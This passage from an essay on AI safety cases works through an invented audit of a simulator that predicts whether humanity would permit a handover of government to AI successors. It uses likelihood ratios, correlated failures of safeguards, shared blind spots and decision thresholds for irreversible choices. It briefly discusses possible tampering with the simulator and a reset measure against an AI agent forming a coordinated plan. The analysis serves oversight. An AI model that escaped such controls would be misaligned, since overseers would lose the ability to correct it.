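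All six premises must hold for the case to succeed. If the auditor were 90 per cent confident in each premise and the premises were independent, the chance that all six held would be 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. However the premises are related, the chance would be at least 40 per cent, because the six 10 per cent doubts add up to 60 per cent. Barrett and colleagues worked through part of a safety case about cyberattacks and found that its seven components each needed about 99.3 per cent confidence to give 95 per cent overall. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method they used, describes confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon. If the auditor has only 50 per cent confidence in robustness, extra re-runs cannot raise confidence in the whole case above 50 per cent.

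Barrett and colleagues point out that this arithmetic has a perverse effect, because every premise added to a case lowers the total. A developer who never mentioned robustness would get a higher total than one who admitted the gap.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most safety cases for advanced AI rely on nobody having found a problem when testing the finished system. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the argument. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that justifies what its writers had already decided to do. The developer of a simulated reflection should therefore begin the case before the run, while it can still change the design to give important questions to several groups, and keep revising the case for as long as anyone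 relies on the verdict.

### Working through the invented audit

Suppose all 300 re-runs match the record. Human panels contradict 54 of the 300 sampled results, compared with about 45 expected for a faithful simulator. Two other companies have run their own simulators from the same starting file. One ended in "permit" and the other in "postpone", so two of the three simulators agree. The challenger disputes the year 8 vote on copied voters, but the auditor has no panels left to test it.

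The auditor wants to know whether humanity would have been more likely to choose "permit" than "postpone", and starts at even odds before learning any simulator's verdict. For each result, the auditor estimates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if "permit" is the more likely human verdict, divided by its probability if "postpone" is. The auditor then multiplies the odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

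If each simulator is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the ratio for the three verdicts is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4. For the re-runs, the auditor assumes that a full match is 96 per cent likely if the verdict is right and 80 per cent likely if it is wrong, since tampering would explain some wrong verdicts. The ratio for the re-runs is therefore 0.96 ÷ 0.8, or 1.2.

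The panels take more work. The simulator passes the published rule, which would fail it at 56 contradictions. But a simulator that reversed about 7 per cent of results would have an expected contradiction rate of 20 per cent, against 15 per cent for a faithful one. The ratio between these two explanations is

(0.15 ÷ 0.20)⁵⁴ × (0.85 ÷ 0.80)²⁴⁶ ≈ 0.54

so the result favours the flawed simulator by nearly two to one. A flawed simulator can still reach the right verdict, however. If faithful simulators produce 60 per cent of right verdicts and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the ratio for the verdict is (0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7), or 0.84.

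A capable challenger can usually find something to dispute, so an unresolved challenge is only weak evidence against the verdict. The auditor estimates a 60 per cent chance of an unresolved challenge if the verdict is right and a 90 per cent chance if it is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67.

| Result | Simulators' errors independent | Simulators' errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
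| Two of three simulators end in "permit" | 4.0 | 1.35 |
| All 300 re-runs match | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Panels contradict 54 of 300 results | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One challenge is unresolved | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Final odds | 2.7 to 1 | 0.91 to 1 |
| Confidence in "permit" | 73 per cent | 48 per cent |

Correlation between the simulators' errors is enough to reduce moderate support for "permit" to slightly less than even odds. The 1.35 comes from the beta-binomial, a standard model in which some questions are harder than others for every simulator. Other patterns of shared error with the same correlation would give higher or lower ratios. The result also depends on the auditor's starting probability. An auditor who began at 80 per cent would finish at 92 per cent with independent errors and 78 per cent with correlated ones.

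Both columns still multiply the four kinds of evidence as if they were independent, which they are not. The panels read the simulator's packets, and the other models probably learned from much of the same text as the simulator, so every check could miss the same facts about how people change over centuries. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in 10 per cent of cases if they always fail together.

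The possibility that every check has the same blind spot limits how much confidence even a perfect audit could justify. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a blind spot, in which case the checks would give good results whether or not the verdict was right. Good results could then multiply the odds that the verdict is right by at most 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Starting from even odds, confidence could not rise above 83 per cent, however many checks the simulator passed.

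Unanimous evidence can even reduce confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this for police line-ups in which witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. They assumed that 1 per cent of line-ups are biased so that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in guilt then never reaches 95 per cent, however many witnesses agree, because a long run of identical answers is more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one. Even with one biased line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. An auditor should be similarly suspicious if 300 human panels never contradict the simulator.

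The unresolved challenge also needs stricter treatment than a ratio of 0.67 gives it. In Barrett and colleagues' method, an open doubt leaves every claim above it unsupported until someone refutes the doubt or the decision-makers knowingly accept the risk. That seems right for the year 8 vote, because one decisive error could make the other favourable results irrelevant. The developer could answer the challenge by showing that "permit" also follows from arguments that don't depend on the vote. Prover-estimator debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, allows the same kind of answer, because an honest prover needs to find only one stable way of dividing up its argument.

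### Decisions other than accept and reject

The auditor should not recommend a permanent handover on odds this close to even, but the run may still be useful.

One option is to run more panels where the simulator did badly. Suppose 60 of the panels considered the moral status of artificial minds and contradicted the simulator 18 times, or 30 per cent. The other 240 contradicted it 36 times, the expected 15 per cent. If the auditor had chosen that topic in advance, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But an auditor who checks enough topics will always find one where the simulator did badly, so only new panels can confirm the pattern. About 42 would probably be enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 15 per cent, and another 30 could test the year 8 vote. All 72 would cost $14.4 million. Even if both results favoured the developer and tripled the odds in the correlated case,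 confidence would reach only 73 per cent.

The developer could also narrow its claim. If the new panels confirm the problem, it could withdraw every result about moral status and keep others, such as those about which safeguards people would demand from an AI government. Barrett and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which weakening a claim can justify more confidence in it. The narrower claim could still help a government design a trial, but it would not support "permit", because the case for a handover depends heavily on whether the successors' experiences matter.

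A third use is to treat the simulator as a source of arguments. This does not require it to predict anyone, because people can judge an argument about copied voters for themselves, whether or not a real group would have thought of it. Jang and colleagues, who favour this still untested use, propose displays that summarise the positions and reasons, let readers trace how each view developed, and compare debates held under different conditions. The record runs to 24 billion words, so whoever selects the arguments has great influence over what readers conclude. The auditor should therefore have the developer and the challenger each make a selection, include arguments from the simulator that ended in "postpone", and leave out the vote counts.

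The government can also postpone the handover and let living people consider these arguments as they continue the debate. In the invented case, the best advice is to combine this with the 72 additional panels. The panels' results could help the government decide whether to try a small, reversible transfer of responsibilities.

### How much proof an irreversible decision needs

Let p be the probability that "permit" is right, L the loss from wrongly permitting a handover, and G the loss from needlessly postponing one. Permitting is the better choice on average only if

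p ÷ (1 − p) > L ÷ G

For a trial that people can end at any time, L may be no larger than G, in which case any odds above even would be enough. If a wrong permanent handover would be three times as bad as a needless postponement, the odds must be above 3 to 1, so neither 2.7 to 1 nor 0.91 to 1 is enough. Both odds also rest on the generous assumption that whatever humanity would conclude is right.

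Barrett and colleagues argue that the required confidence should rise with the harm a system could do, and Dung and Mai recommend more caution when safeguards share weaknesses. Ancient Jewish courts applied a similar principle to executions. Gunn and colleagues quote a Talmudic rule that judges had to wait until the next day before passing a death sentence, in the hope of finding new points for the defence. If the judges unanimously found the defendant guilty, they had to acquit.

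The best argument against a very high bar is that delay can also cause irreversible losses. Suppose humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that destroys its future, and that a well-founded handover would end this risk while a mistaken one would destroy that future. If waiting would eventually lead to the right decision, the government should permit the handover now only if its confidence that the handover is well-founded exceeds humanity's chance of surviving the wait. That chance is 99 per cent for a ten-year wait and 74 per cent for a 300-year one. A defender of the simulation could add that if shared blind spots limit confidence to 83 per cent, no evidence could meet a bar of 99 per cent.

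For a ten-year postponement, the high bar still seems justified, because the government can gather better evidence and then decide again. But thirty such postponements add up to 300 years and, on these figures, a 26 per cent chance of losing everything. At each review, the government should therefore count the total delay instead of treating each decade as a separate choice with almost no risk. A permanent ban on AI successors would need as much proof as a permanent handover.

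Reversible trials can also add up to a change that is hard to reverse. Transferring ten public offices to an AI system for five years may be easy to undo, but after a hundred transfers, nobody may have the authority or experience to take the offices back. The debate sketch deals with a similar risk by resetting the agent's datacentre after each task, so that small errors cannot accumulate into a coordinated plan. Before the first trial, a government could limit how many offices it will transfer in total. It could also require people to run each transferred office again before it transfers any more.
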